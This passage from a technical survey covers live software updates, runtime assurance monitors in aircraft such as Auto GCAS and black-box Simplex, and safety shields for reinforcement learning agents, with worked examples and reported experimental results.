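Suppose the conversion is correct, but the old withdrawal function is still on the stack. It has checked that the customer can withdraw $50 and is waiting for the cash machine to respond. The update arrives and sets "available" to $70. The old function then resumes and subtracts $50 from the balance, but it doesn't change "available", which didn't exist when the function was written. The balance is now $50 and "available" is still $70, so the new code would let the customer withdraw $70 from an account that holds $50.

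The old and new programs are both correct in this example. A proof about each version separately would miss both failures.

### What counts as a valid update

*Specifying and Verifying the Correctness of Dynamic Software Updates* (Hayden, Magill and colleagues, 2012) reviews earlier attempts to define a correct update. Jeff Kramer and Jeff Magee required the updated program to keep all the observable behaviour of the old one. Toby Bloom and Mark Day objected that this would rule out bug fixes and new features.

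Gupta, Jalote and Barua (1996), in *A formal framework for on-line software version change*, gave a looser definition, under which an update is valid if the program eventually reaches a state that the new version could have reached on its own. They also proved that no algorithm can decide for every update whether it is valid.

An algorithm that could decide whether an update is valid would solve the halting problem. We can add any program Q to the new version as a function that the new version never calls, and write a conversion that starts the updated program at the beginning of Q and sends it to the main loop when Q finishes. The update is valid if Q finishes, because the program then reaches an ordinary state of the new version, and invalid if Q runs forever.

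Engineers can still prove that a particular update is valid. Gupta and colleagues worked out conditions that guarantee validity for programs in a procedural language like C. Some valid updates fail conditions like these, just as some harmless programs fail an admission check.

Hayden and colleagues found a problem with the definition itself. Version 1.1.2 of the file server vsftpd introduced a limit on the number of connections from one computer. Say the limit is five and a computer already has eight connections open when the update arrives. If they stay open indefinitely, the server never reaches a state that the new version could have reached, so the update is invalid, even though users want to keep their connections. An update that cut off every connection would be valid, but it would have little advantage over restarting the server. Hayden and colleagues concluded that programmers should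 specify what each update has to preserve, because no single definition fits every case.

### Checking types

Stoyle and colleagues looked for a condition that a compiler could check. When an update changes a type, such as the list of fields in an account record, the programmer supplies a function that converts existing records. The compiler marks every place where the code relies on a record's layout, for example by reading its balance, but not where it only passes the record along. The update may go ahead if no old code that can still run relies on the layout of a changed type. Stoyle and colleagues call this condition "con-freeness" because that old code is free of concrete uses of the type, meaning uses that rely on its layout.

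The old withdrawal function in the bank example fails the test because it still has to subtract $50 from the balance, so the system rejects the update at that moment. If the function only had to return a result, the update could go ahead even with the function on the stack.

Stoyle and colleagues give the example of an operating-system function that looks up a handler for a network request and then calls it with three arguments. An update adds a fourth argument, a security cookie. The update is harmless after the call, but if it arrives between the lookup and the call, the old code passes three arguments to a handler that expects four.

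The compiler can work this out in advance. For each point where an update might happen, it lists the types that old code may still rely on, and an update there may change any type that isn't on the list. In the network example, the list has three types near the start of the function, two just before the call and none after it. The analysis only needs to consider code that the program will return to, because later calls go to the new versions. Stoyle and colleagues proved that updates that meet their conditions never cause a type error.

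Changes to types are fairly rare. Between versions 2.4.20 and 2.4.21 of Linux, 36 of 1,214 record definitions changed, and 21 of those changes added or removed fields.

The careless conversion passes this check because it puts a number in a field that should hold a number. Catching it requires stating what the number means.

### Checking both versions as one program

Hayden and colleagues have the programmer write that statement from a client's point of view. For the bank, the statement could be that if the program accepts a card payment, the balance still covers the payment after any sequence of other operations. The specification leaves the amounts and the other operations open, so it covers many possible runs.

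Ordinary verification tools can't handle a program that turns into another, so Hayden and colleagues merge the two versions into one. They rename the new functions and send every call to an old function through a small piece of code that chooses the old or new version, depending on whether the update has happened. At each point where an update is allowed, the merged program arbitrarily chooses whether to update, and runs the conversion if it does. A function that is already running finishes in its old version, as it would in a real update.

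They proved that the merged program can violate a specification if and only if the real program could violate it with that update. A tool that explores every choice therefore checks the update at every permitted moment. In the bank example, the tool would find the run in which the customer makes a $30 card payment, the update sets "available" to $100, and the customer withdraws $90.

The team tried this on six successive updates to Redis, a widely used database with about 12,000 lines of C. Four of the updates required conversion code. A tool called Otter, which runs a program on symbols instead of particular values, took between four seconds and five minutes to check each specification. Checking a merged program took four times as long, on average, as checking a single version. Otter detected the problem every time the team left out conversion code or put a simple mistake in it. A more thorough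 tool, Thor, could not handle Redis, but it fully verified several updates to small programs. It also found a mistake the team had made by accident, which could have caused a crash in a conversion that removed duplicates from a list.

The Redis results are weaker than a proof. To keep the analysis manageable, the team limited "any sequence of other operations" to a single operation, so Otter would miss a fault that appears only after two. The method also leaves out the server's networking code and doesn't yet cover multithreaded programs.

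### Live updates in practice

The programming language Erlang, which Ericsson developed for telephone exchanges, has built-in support for replacing code while it runs. It keeps up to two versions of each module. A process keeps running the old version until it makes a call that includes the module's name, which switches it to the new one. Programmers can supply a function that converts the process's data at that point. If someone loads a third version, Erlang kills any process still running the first. Erlang processes normally share no memory, so old code in one process can't damage data that another has already converted.

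The Linux kernel has no such separation, and its administrators often put off security patches because a reboot interrupts everything the machine is doing. *Ksplice* (Arnold and Kaashoek, 2009) presented a system that patches the kernel without a reboot. They tried it on all 64 significant security patches for 32-bit PCs from May 2005 to May 2008. Of these, 56 required no new code, and the other eight needed about 17 lines each.

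Arnold's thesis *Ksplice* (2008) describes a system for patching a running kernel. Ksplice compiles the kernel with and without the patch and compares the results to find the functions that changed. It then loads the new versions and writes a jump at the start of each old function to its replacement. Comparing compiled code matters because compilers sometimes copy a short function into the functions that call it. A tool that looked only at the source could replace the original and leave vulnerable copies in use.

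Before it writes the jumps, Ksplice stops every processor and examines every thread's stack. If any thread is inside a function that is about to change, or will return to one, Ksplice lets the kernel continue and tries again after a short delay. After several failures it gives up. It can't replace the kernel's main scheduling function, which is always on some thread's stack because sleeping threads wait inside it.

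Arnold's thesis covered an earlier set of 50 patches, and the automatic method could not apply eight of them. Six of these changed the initial value of some data, and two added a field to a record, as the bank's update did. Arnold counted each of the other patches as successful if the kernel showed no problems while it compiled another kernel and handled network traffic. This test is useful, but it doesn't prove that the updates were correct.

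A program waiting for network data can block a patch, just as a sleeping thread can. Oracle, which now owns Ksplice, solves this with a mechanism Linux uses to hibernate laptops. The mechanism wakes the waiting programs and moves them out of the functions Ksplice needs to replace.

Linux now has its own live patching, described in the kernel documentation's *Livepatch*. It switches tasks to the patched code one at a time instead of stopping the whole machine. A task switches when none of the affected functions are on its stack, or when it leaves the kernel. The transition usually takes a few seconds, but one stuck task can delay it indefinitely. An administrator can cancel the transition or force it through. After forcing it, the administrator should plan a reboot and apply no more live patches.

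Old and new functions run side by side during the transition. This is harmless if the patch only adds a missing bounds check, but with the bank's update, old withdrawal code running in one task could corrupt a record that new code in another task relies on. Kpatch's *patch author guide* recommends storing a new field separately from the original record, as a "shadow variable". Old code can then still read the record correctly, but it doesn't update the new field.

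*System State Changes*, in the Linux kernel documentation, warns that shadow variables can also make it unsafe to return to an earlier patch or the original kernel. In a proposed revision of the live-patching documentation, Mladek (2025) tied each shadow variable's lifetime to a recorded state change. The documentation for the August 2026 development kernel still has chapters on shadow variables and state changes. Live patching works best for small, urgent fixes, and LWN describes it as an emergency measure, not a way to replace the kernel gradually.

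### What engineers have to prove

Let I be the old invariant, J the new one and c the conversion. A live change has three proof obligations:

1. For every state s in which the update may happen, if I holds in s, then J holds in c(s).
2. No old code runs on converted data.
3. Until the operators confirm the update, they can return to the old version. This requires a reverse conversion r such that I holds in r(s) for every state s that the new version might have reached.

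Engineers also have to prove that the new code preserves J. Together with the first two obligations, this means that the program always satisfies the invariant of the version in use. The invariant I holds until the update, the conversion establishes J, and only code that preserves J runs afterwards.

In the bank example, the correct conversion sets "available" to the balance minus the pending payments. Under the old invariant this can't be negative, so the new invariant holds. The reverse conversion deletes "available", and the balance still covers the pending payments, so the old invariant holds.

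Going back is harder if the new version can do something the old one couldn't. Suppose the update also lets customers overdraw by $50, and a day later an account has a balance of −$20. The old invariant doesn't allow a negative balance, and no conversion can make the balance valid without misstating what the customer owes. Restoring a copy of the data from before the update would erase every deposit made since then. The bank could avoid the problem by keeping overdrafts switched off until it confirms the update.

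Gluch and Weinstock (1997) report in *Workshop on the State of the Practice in Dependably Upgrading Critical Systems* that engineers at the workshop wanted tools for this kind of reverse conversion. Gluch and Weinstock also point out that operators can no longer go back once they trust the new version enough to remove the old one.

### What a separate core changes

Suppose the bank moves its ledger of balances and pending payments into a trusted core, which approves a withdrawal only if the remaining balance covers the pending payments. The rest of the program is untrusted and can only request withdrawals. A careless conversion may still set any "available" figure it keeps to $100, but the core checks its own ledger and refuses the $90 withdrawal. The ledger's invariant no longer depends on any of the three obligations, because the update hasn't changed the core's code or data. Simplex has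 the same separation, as Feiler and Li describe in *Consistency in Dynamic Reconfiguration*, so its fallback doesn't need a faulty controller's data.

The obligations still apply to anything the core doesn't check. If the untrusted component remembers customers' standing orders, a bad conversion could send the rent to the wrong person, and the core would allow the payment if the balance was high enough. Restoring the old code wouldn't correct the standing orders. An AI agent that saves a false note and then returns to an earlier version of its code can still read the note and act on it. The system has to restore the memory as well as the code to undo such a change, and even then it can't recall a payment already sent.

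The core also has to keep its own records when the untrusted component changes. Schneider's automaton blocks all messages once a program has read a secret file. If the core reset the automaton for each new version, the old version could leave the secret in memory and the new one could send it. Similarly, if the untrusted component's memory held the running total for a spending limit, a faulty conversion could set it back to zero. The core should hold both records, which then need no conversion unless the core itself changes.

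## Runtime assurance in aircraft since the 2000s

Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). This can happen when pilots pass out in a tight turn, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate on a target for too long. Since 2014 the US Air Force has used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over an F-16's controls just before it would hit the ground. The system works like Simplex, with the human pilot as the untrusted component.

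### A recovery at the last moment

Auto GCAS on the F-16 has a single recovery manoeuvre, which is to roll the wings level and pull up at 5 g. While the pilot flies, the system keeps predicting the path the aircraft would take if the manoeuvre began immediately, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. According to the Air Force Reserve Command, the autopilot starts the recovery at the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile, and keeps pulling up until the aircraft is sure to clear the ground. Because the system predicts one path at a time, it avoids having to calculate the whole recoverable set in advance, which the ellipsoid method requires.

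A rough calculation shows how long the system can wait before starting a recovery. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 400 knots loses about 103 metres of height per second. If it takes one second to roll and then pulls up at a net 4 g, it loses another 145 metres during the pull-up. The recovery therefore has to begin about 250 metres above flat ground, plus a safety buffer.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out while turning at nearly 9 g, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, in another aircraft, shouted "two recover" over the radio three times. Auto GCAS took over at about the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

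Lockheed Martin developed its ground collision avoidance system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gave the latest count of what the system has saved, at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). The laboratory gave the same figures in June 2023 (Castrejon, *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*, 2023), so the count may be out of date.

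### Why preventing the crash came third

The designers ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, then "do not interfere", then "prevent collisions". The first requirement means that the recovery must not start during aerial refuelling, at too low a speed, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. The second means that it must not start during a landing and that the pilot can switch the system off. The pilot can also choose a mode for low-level flying, which has smaller safety buffers and gives less protection.

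An off switch is a serious flaw by Anderson's standard for a reference monitor, because the check is no longer always invoked. But Hobbs and colleagues report that the ranking and the off switch were important in getting pilots to accept the system. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off.

A 1995 study tested what pilots would tolerate by having them fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The researchers measured how many seconds remained before a recovery would only just scrape the ground, and set the threshold at 1.5 seconds. If Auto GCAS starts a recovery with less time than that remaining, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the recovery doesn't count as a nuisance. In the 30-degree dive above, 1.5 seconds is about 155 metres of height. The buffers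 and the errors in the map and navigation all have to fit within that margin.

### Switching and filtering

Auto GCAS intervenes by switching from the pilot's commands to its own manoeuvre. A filter instead changes the untrusted component's command only as much as safety requires.

Many filters use a *control barrier function*, h, which is zero or positive in the safe states and negative elsewhere. The safe states must form a set that the vehicle can always stay in with the commands it has available. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

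dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the safe set, h is large and may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all, so the vehicle can't leave.

Take a robot that moves along a line towards a wall d metres away. Its command u is its speed, which it can change at once. Let h = d and α(h) = 0.5h. Since dh/dt = −u, the condition becomes u ≤ 0.5d. At each step the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

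minimise (u − u₀)² subject to u ≤ 0.5d,

where u₀ is the speed the untrusted component requested. The answer is whichever is smaller, u₀ or 0.5d. If the component keeps requesting 3 m/s, it gets 3 m/s until the wall is 6 metres away. At 4 metres the filter allows 2 m/s, and at 1 metre it allows 0.5 m/s.

Most vehicles can't change speed at once. If the command u is an acceleration and v is the speed, then h = d no longer works, because dh/dt is −v whatever the command is. Hobbs and colleagues use a function that includes speed. If the vehicle can accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s², it can stop in time when v² ≤ 2d, so they take h = 2d − v². Then dh/dt = −2v(1 + u). With α(h) = h, the condition while the vehicle moves towards the wall is

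u ≤ (2d − v²)/(2v) − 1.

Suppose the vehicle is 2 metres from the wall, moving at 1 m/s. If the untrusted component requests full acceleration, the filter allows 0.5 m/s². At 1 metre and the same speed, the filter brakes at 0.5 m/s². At the edge of the safe set, where v² = 2d, it brakes fully.

A switch that checks every 0.1 seconds would allow full acceleration in the first two cases, because the vehicle could still stop afterwards. It would then brake fully at the last moment. The filter intervenes earlier and more gently. Designers can adjust this trade-off through α. With α(h) = 5h, the filter would also allow full acceleration at 1 metre.

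With more variables, the filter minimises the squared distance between the requested command and the one it sends. For many vehicles, dh/dt depends linearly on the command, so this is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly. The Robotarium, a laboratory where members of the public can run their own code on real robots, uses such a filter to prevent collisions, so its staff don't have to verify users' code.

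Finding a suitable h for a filter is as hard as finding a large recoverable set for Simplex. The filter also adds its optimisation software to the trusted core, and Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a fallback in case that software finds no solution.

### Black-box Simplex

Simplex needs a fallback that engineers have proved safe, which can be very difficult for a complicated vehicle. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace that proof with a check during the run. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, which are computers that control physical equipment.) At each step:

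1. The untrusted component proposes a command.
2. A second controller, also unproven, adds further commands that should bring the system to safety.
3. The decision module simulates the whole sequence. It also checks that the system would stay safe if it repeated the last command forever.
4. If the sequence passes, the decision module stores it in place of the previous one. Otherwise it keeps the previous one.
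5. The system carries out the first command in the stored sequence and deletes it from the list.

A car might have stored the plan "drive on for one step, then brake to a stop". If every later proposal fails the check, the car follows that plan.

The safety proof relies on the fact that after the system executes the first command of a safe sequence, the remaining commands are still safe. If the decision module and its model of the vehicle are correct, a system that starts with a safe sequence therefore always has one stored, whatever the two controllers do. A recovery block, by contrast, can run out of alternates.

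A decision module that rejected everything would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues proved a second theorem. The untrusted component keeps full control if each of its commands can be followed by a safe sequence of commands, the second controller always finds such a sequence, and the decision module accepts every safe sequence.

Mehmood and colleagues tested black-box Simplex in two sets of simulations. In the first, 12 robots started on a circle and crossed to the opposite side. The decision module rejected proposals ten times, and all the robots arrived without coming closer than 1.724 units to each other. The required minimum was 1.7. The second used F-16 models and neural networks based on a collision-avoidance system for drones. The networks were originally designed for two aircraft, but Mehmood and colleagues ran them for every pair in a group. With three aircraft, two passed within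 175 feet of each other under the networks alone. Black-box Simplex, set to a minimum of 1,500 feet, kept them 1,602 feet apart. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while black-box Simplex kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart, and they circled somewhat like cars in a roundabout.

Black-box Simplex also interfered less than the networks alone. With four aircraft, both designs were safe, but the networks alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, which meant long detours. Black-box Simplex let them pass at 1,600 feet.

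The main drawback is computing time. For seven robots with uncertain positions or small disturbances, a laptop could check a sequence in about two milliseconds. The F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. At that speed, simulating one minute of flight for 15 aircraft one after another takes about 16 seconds, but the system chooses a new strategy every two seconds. A real version would need faster code or several processors. If a check takes too long, the system follows the stored sequence, which keeps it safe but takes control away from the untrusted component more often.

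### Neural networks at the controls

The US Air Force lets AI fly the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 used for testing, under a runtime monitor. Castrejon describes how engineers set limits narrower than the aircraft's own, for example on speed, and a human pilot takes over if the AI exceeds them. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that an AI agent flew 27 intercepts against a live target on this aircraft over eight flights. The fallback is a test pilot, whom engineers trust because of training and experience, since nobody can prove a person correct.

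Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment company, tried a design with an automatic fallback for steering an aircraft on the ground. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a neural network that estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centre line of a runway or taxiway. Three monitors estimate the same distance in other ways:

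- One adds up velocity readings from GPS.
- One finds the line with conventional image processing.
- One adds up acceleration readings from inertial sensors.

A fourth monitor checks whether the current image resembles the network's training data. A selector chooses the most reliable estimate, and a second module then lets the aircraft continue, slows it down or stops it. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to correct itself, avoiding unnecessary stops on the runway. The team generated the selector and the second module from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct.

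To provoke failures, the team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer gives no failure rates or counts of unnecessary stops, so the demonstration shows that the design can work but not how reliably it does so.

The monitors are also less independent than they look. The image-processing estimate can reset the GPS estimate, and either can supply the starting point for the inertial one, so an error in one monitor could spread to the others.

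Cofer asks whether engineers can build monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network. For taxiing, the fallback is simple because the aircraft can stop. The monitors are harder because one of them has to find the same line in the same camera images as the network. If conventional image processing did this well enough in all conditions, the network would be unnecessary. The design makes most sense where checking an answer roughly is much easier than finding a good one. This is probably true of keeping an aircraft somewhere on a wide runway, but it may not be true of recognising every possible obstacle there.

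### False alarms and conflicting monitors

A small false-alarm rate can still be too high because real emergencies are rare. If an aircraft faces a real collision threat once in 100,000 flight hours and its monitor raises a false alarm once in 10,000 hours, ten of every eleven alarms will be false. False alarms are harder to tolerate in an aircraft than in a lift door, because an unnecessary 5-g pull-up can ruin a mission, while reopening a door causes only a short delay.

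Another problem is that when a switch returns control as soon as the vehicle is safe, the untrusted component may immediately repeat the command that triggered the switch. The vehicle then alternates between full acceleration and full braking, which wears out its motors and is unpleasant for passengers. Auto GCAS avoids this by holding its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

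NASA researchers have proved general rules for when switching is safe. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used a theorem prover that checks every step of the argument. (UAS are unmanned aircraft systems, or drones.) Engineers have to prove three things about a particular system:

- It starts in a safe state from which either controller can take over.
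- Until the next check, the untrusted component can't make the system unsafe or take it beyond the fallback's reach.
- The fallback keeps the system safe from any state in which it might take over.

To allow switching back, they also have to prove that the conditions for using the untrusted component hold again whenever the fallback hands over.

The longer the time between checks, the earlier an aircraft has to start avoiding a collision. In one of NASA's examples, two drones fly towards each other and one must move aside. Suppose they have to stay 18 metres apart, each flies at up to 10 m/s, and the one that moves can accelerate sideways at 4 m/s². Moving 18 metres aside takes 3 seconds, and the drones approach each other at up to 20 m/s. With a check every 0.5 seconds, the drone has to start moving aside when the other is 18 + 20 × 3.5 = 88 metres away. Each extra tenth of a second between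 checks adds 2 metres to that distance.

Sensor errors can make the core dangerous. If the navigation system wrongly reported that an F-16 was upside down, Auto GCAS could roll it over and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks its sensors and won't start a recovery if one has failed. That is reasonable with an alert pilot on board, but it would leave an aircraft flown by software alone without protection. For smaller errors, a core can check every state the vehicle might be in. In the robot study by Mehmood and colleagues, uncertainty about speed made the range of possible positions grow along the planned path, so longer plans needed more room.

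Combining several monitors is harder still. Monitors that can only halt a program never conflict, because halting satisfies all of them. An aircraft in flight has no action that always satisfies every monitor. Suppose a ground monitor requires a climb of at least 5 m/s, and an air-traffic monitor allows at most 2 m/s because another aircraft is just above. The pilot could obey either rule alone, but no climb rate satisfies both.

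One solution is to design the monitors together. The Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System chooses a manoeuvre that avoids both the ground and other aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues say joint design produces better manoeuvres but takes much more time and money. In 2021 the Air Force Research Laboratory said that an unsolved problem with the data link was keeping the system out of service. The alternative is to keep the monitors separate and deal with the most urgent danger first. This makes each monitor easier to verify and replace, but an aircraft avoiding a hill might enter forbidden airspace.

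### Standards and regulators

Aviation rules make it difficult to certify a neural network directly. Hobbs and colleagues note that catastrophic failures in a commercial aircraft must occur less than about once per billion flight hours. Developers must also show that their software meets its requirements and does nothing else, but Cofer points out that they can't trace a network's behaviour to written requirements in the usual way.

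Another route is F3269, a standard that ASTM International first published in 2017. It describes how to keep a drone flying within safe bounds when it contains complex functions that nobody can fully verify. The first version followed the Simplex design, and the second also allowed filters. According to Cofer, the goal was to let developers keep changing the complex function without recertifying the whole aircraft, though only the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can permit this.

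Regulators have so far been cautious about software that changes in service. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that keep learning afterwards. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance from the same year covers only models that stay fixed after approval. In November 2025 the European agency published its first proposed rules for AI in aviation and consulted on them into February 2026.

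The Simplex guarantee doesn't depend on the untrusted component, but regulators still have reason to care about changes to that component, because an aircraft whose fallback takes over every few minutes can't carry out its mission. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main controller and can't replace that confidence.

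## Shields for reinforcement learning since 2015

Aviation regulators prefer systems that finish learning before they enter service, but an aircraft or robot also has to be safe while it learns. In *reinforcement learning*, a program called the agent repeatedly observes its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and the learning algorithm keeps adjusting the policy to increase the total reward.

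A reinforcement learning agent is an unusually difficult untrusted component. It has to try actions, often at random, to find out what they do, so sooner or later it will try dangerous ones. It can learn from a penalty for crashing only after it has crashed. Its policy also changes with every update, so a proof about one version may not hold for the next. A *shield* avoids both problems by limiting the agent to actions that keep it safe whatever its policy is.

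### Shields for hardware

Shields began as a way to correct faulty circuits. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a traffic light controller where a farm road crosses a highway. The controller may use sensors, timers and pedestrian buttons, which makes it too complex to verify, but its critical rules are short. The two roads must never both have green, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other.

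Their tool turns such rules into a small circuit that sits between the controller and the lights. Because the lights always need a signal, the circuit has to correct a bad output in the same time step, and it changes as little as possible. It can't halt the controller or hold back its output, as the monitors of Schneider and Ligatti can. The tool produced the traffic-light shield in a fraction of a second, and the circuit needed only 5 memory cells and 41 logic gates.

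The tool doesn't use the controller's design, so the shield works with any controller, which a learning agent also needs. But an agent that moves through the world needs a shield that plans ahead, and this requires a model of how the world responds to the agent's actions.

### Computing a shield for a water tank

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, combine two automata. One tracks whether the agent has broken a safety rule, like Schneider's security automata. The other is a simplified model of the environment, which lists everything that could happen after each action. The computation treats the two as a game in which the environment tries to make the agent break the rule:

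1. Mark every state that breaks the rule as lost.
2. In each remaining state, look for an action that avoids the lost states however the environment responds. If there is none, mark that state as lost too.
3. Repeat step 2 until a full pass finds nothing new.

The states that remain form the *winning region*. The shield allows an action only if every possible response leaves the agent inside it.

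One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve, and tries to save energy without knowing in advance how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and after each switch the valve must keep its position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

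In whole litres, the level has to stay between 1 and 99. It falls by 0 or 1 litre per second with the valve closed, and rises by 0, 1 or 2 with it open. The computation then goes as follows:

| Valve | Levels lost in pass 1 | Levels lost in pass 2 | Winning levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must stay closed 1 more second | 1 | None | 2–99 |
| Must stay closed 2 more seconds | 1 | 2 | 3–99 |
| Must stay open 1 more second | 98, 99 | None | 1–97 |
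| Must stay open 2 more seconds | 98, 99 | 96, 97 | 1–95 |
| Free to switch | None | None | 1–99 |

At 1 litre, the tank may run dry if the valve has to stay closed, so the first pass removes those states. The second pass removes the state with 2 litres and two seconds to go, because the level may fall to 1 litre with one second to go. The upper limits follow in the same way, and a third pass removes no more states.

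The agent may therefore close an open valve only at 4 litres or more. From 4 litres, the level can fall to 3 with two seconds left, which is still a winning state, but from 3 it could fall to 2, which is not. Similarly, the agent may open a closed valve only at 93 litres or less. Alshiekh and colleagues found the same two limits by solving a game with 602 states.

If the highest safe level were 6 litres instead of 99, the computation would remove every state. Opening the valve when the tank held even 1 litre could add 6 litres in three seconds, and leaving it closed would eventually empty the tank. No shield would exist for that tank, so engineers would have to change the tank or the rule.

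The winning region is a recoverable set. Simplex's designers choose a fallback first and then find the states it can handle, whereas solving the game takes every way of acting into account and so gives the largest recoverable set that the model allows. The shield is also no stricter than necessary. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that it blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, that action would risk a violation whatever the agent did next.

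### Before or after the agent chooses

A shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses or correct its choice afterwards. If the tank holds 95 litres and the valve is closed, the first kind of shield lists only "stay closed", while the second lets the agent request "open" but keeps the valve closed.

The first kind lets the agent choose among safe actions, but the learning algorithm has to accept a list of permitted actions. The second kind works with any agent, including one that has finished learning and has no information about the shield, but it complicates learning. If the agent requests "open", the shield keeps the valve closed, and the algorithm credits the reward to "open", the agent may learn to prefer "open", which is harmless only while the shield is on. Punishing the agent for each correction discourages unsafe requests but doesn't guarantee that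 the final policy has none. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in either case. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Könighofer and colleagues (2025), recommends crediting the reward to the action that the shield carried out.

Neither kind of shield stops a learning algorithm from converging on a best policy. The environment and shield together act as another environment, so any existing proof of convergence still applies, as long as the shield follows a fixed rule and the agent can observe whatever the shield's decisions depend on, such as how long the valve has to stay closed. The agent then converges to the best policy that the shield permits, which may earn less reward than the best policy without a shield.

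### What the experiments found

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on robots in grid mazes, a simulated car, the Atari game Seaquest and the water tank. The computing times they report for the shields are all two seconds or less. The shielded agents never broke a rule. The shielded car learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. On the water tank, the shielded and unshielded agents both found the best policy, but the shielded ones needed much less time. In Seaquest, the shield made no difference to the score.

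Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, tried a harder problem, the arcade game PAC-MAN, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. They report averages over 300 training games, in mazes that grew with the number of ghosts:

| Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
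| 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

In a simulated warehouse, shielding a forklift at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised its success rate from 16 to 71 per cent. These results are good evidence that shields help early in training, when an unshielded agent learns mostly by getting caught. They are weaker evidence about the final policies, because 300 games is a short training run and the agents were simple.

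The four-ghost maze also shows how quickly the computation grows. A full model of a PAC-MAN maze has about 10⁵⁰ states, mainly because it tracks which dots have been eaten. Leaving out the dots, which don't affect safety, reduces the model to about 10¹² states. Jansen and colleagues also treated each ghost separately and looked only ten steps ahead, but the shield for the largest maze still took about five and a half hours to compute. Looking ten steps ahead also wasn't enough to keep several ghosts from surrounding the player.

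The time needed to solve a safety game grows in proportion to the size of the model, but each added variable multiplies that size. Könighofer and colleagues put the current limit at billions of states and note that real applications may need far more. For continuous quantities such as speed, engineers can use other methods, including control barrier functions.

### Shields that allow some risk

The original kind of shield blocks any action that could lead to an accident, however unlikely the accident is. If every action carries some risk, no such shield exists. Jansen and colleagues therefore calculate the lowest risk the agent could still achieve after each action, and compare it with the risk of the safest action available. When their parameter δ is 0.5, the shield allows an action if its risk is at most twice the lowest. Könighofer and colleagues describe a version that uses a fixed limit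 on risk instead.

Neither rule limits the total risk, because both assume that the agent will behave as safely as possible after each action. Suppose the limit is 10 per cent, and a shortcut carries an 8 per cent risk of a crash each time. The fixed-limit shield allows the shortcut every time, because the agent could avoid all later ones. Over four shortcuts, the chance of a crash is 1 − 0.92⁴, or about 28 per cent.

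Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can stop every agent that exceeds a limit on the probability of failure while leaving alone every agent that stays within it. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of an environment with random outcomes.) Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into the left or right corridor, each with a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the limit on crashes is 50 per cent. An agent that takes only one of the shortcuts crashes half the time, which is acceptable, but an agent that takes both always crashes. When the robot is in the left corridor, the shield can't observe what the agent would have done in the right one, so it must either block an acceptable agent or let an unacceptable one through.

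Their own shields keep the total risk within the limit but block some safe agents. The shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each run, it adds choices the agent tried to make, provided the worst combination of allowed choices stays within the limit. In one simulated drone delivery with a 20 per cent limit, the agent alone crashed 24 per cent of the time. A shield that allowed no avoidable risk accepted 21 per cent of the agent's actions. The new shield accepted 54 per cent, with a crash rate of 16 per cent. The method in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Le Court et al., 2025) also guarantees a limit on total risk, if the designers know the environment's safety-related behaviour.

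Heck and colleagues also found that the shield must not change during a run. In the corridor example, a shield that updates at every step could add the left shortcut when the robot is on the left and the right shortcut when it is on the right. Each updated shield would be safe by itself, but the robot would always crash.

### When the model is wrong

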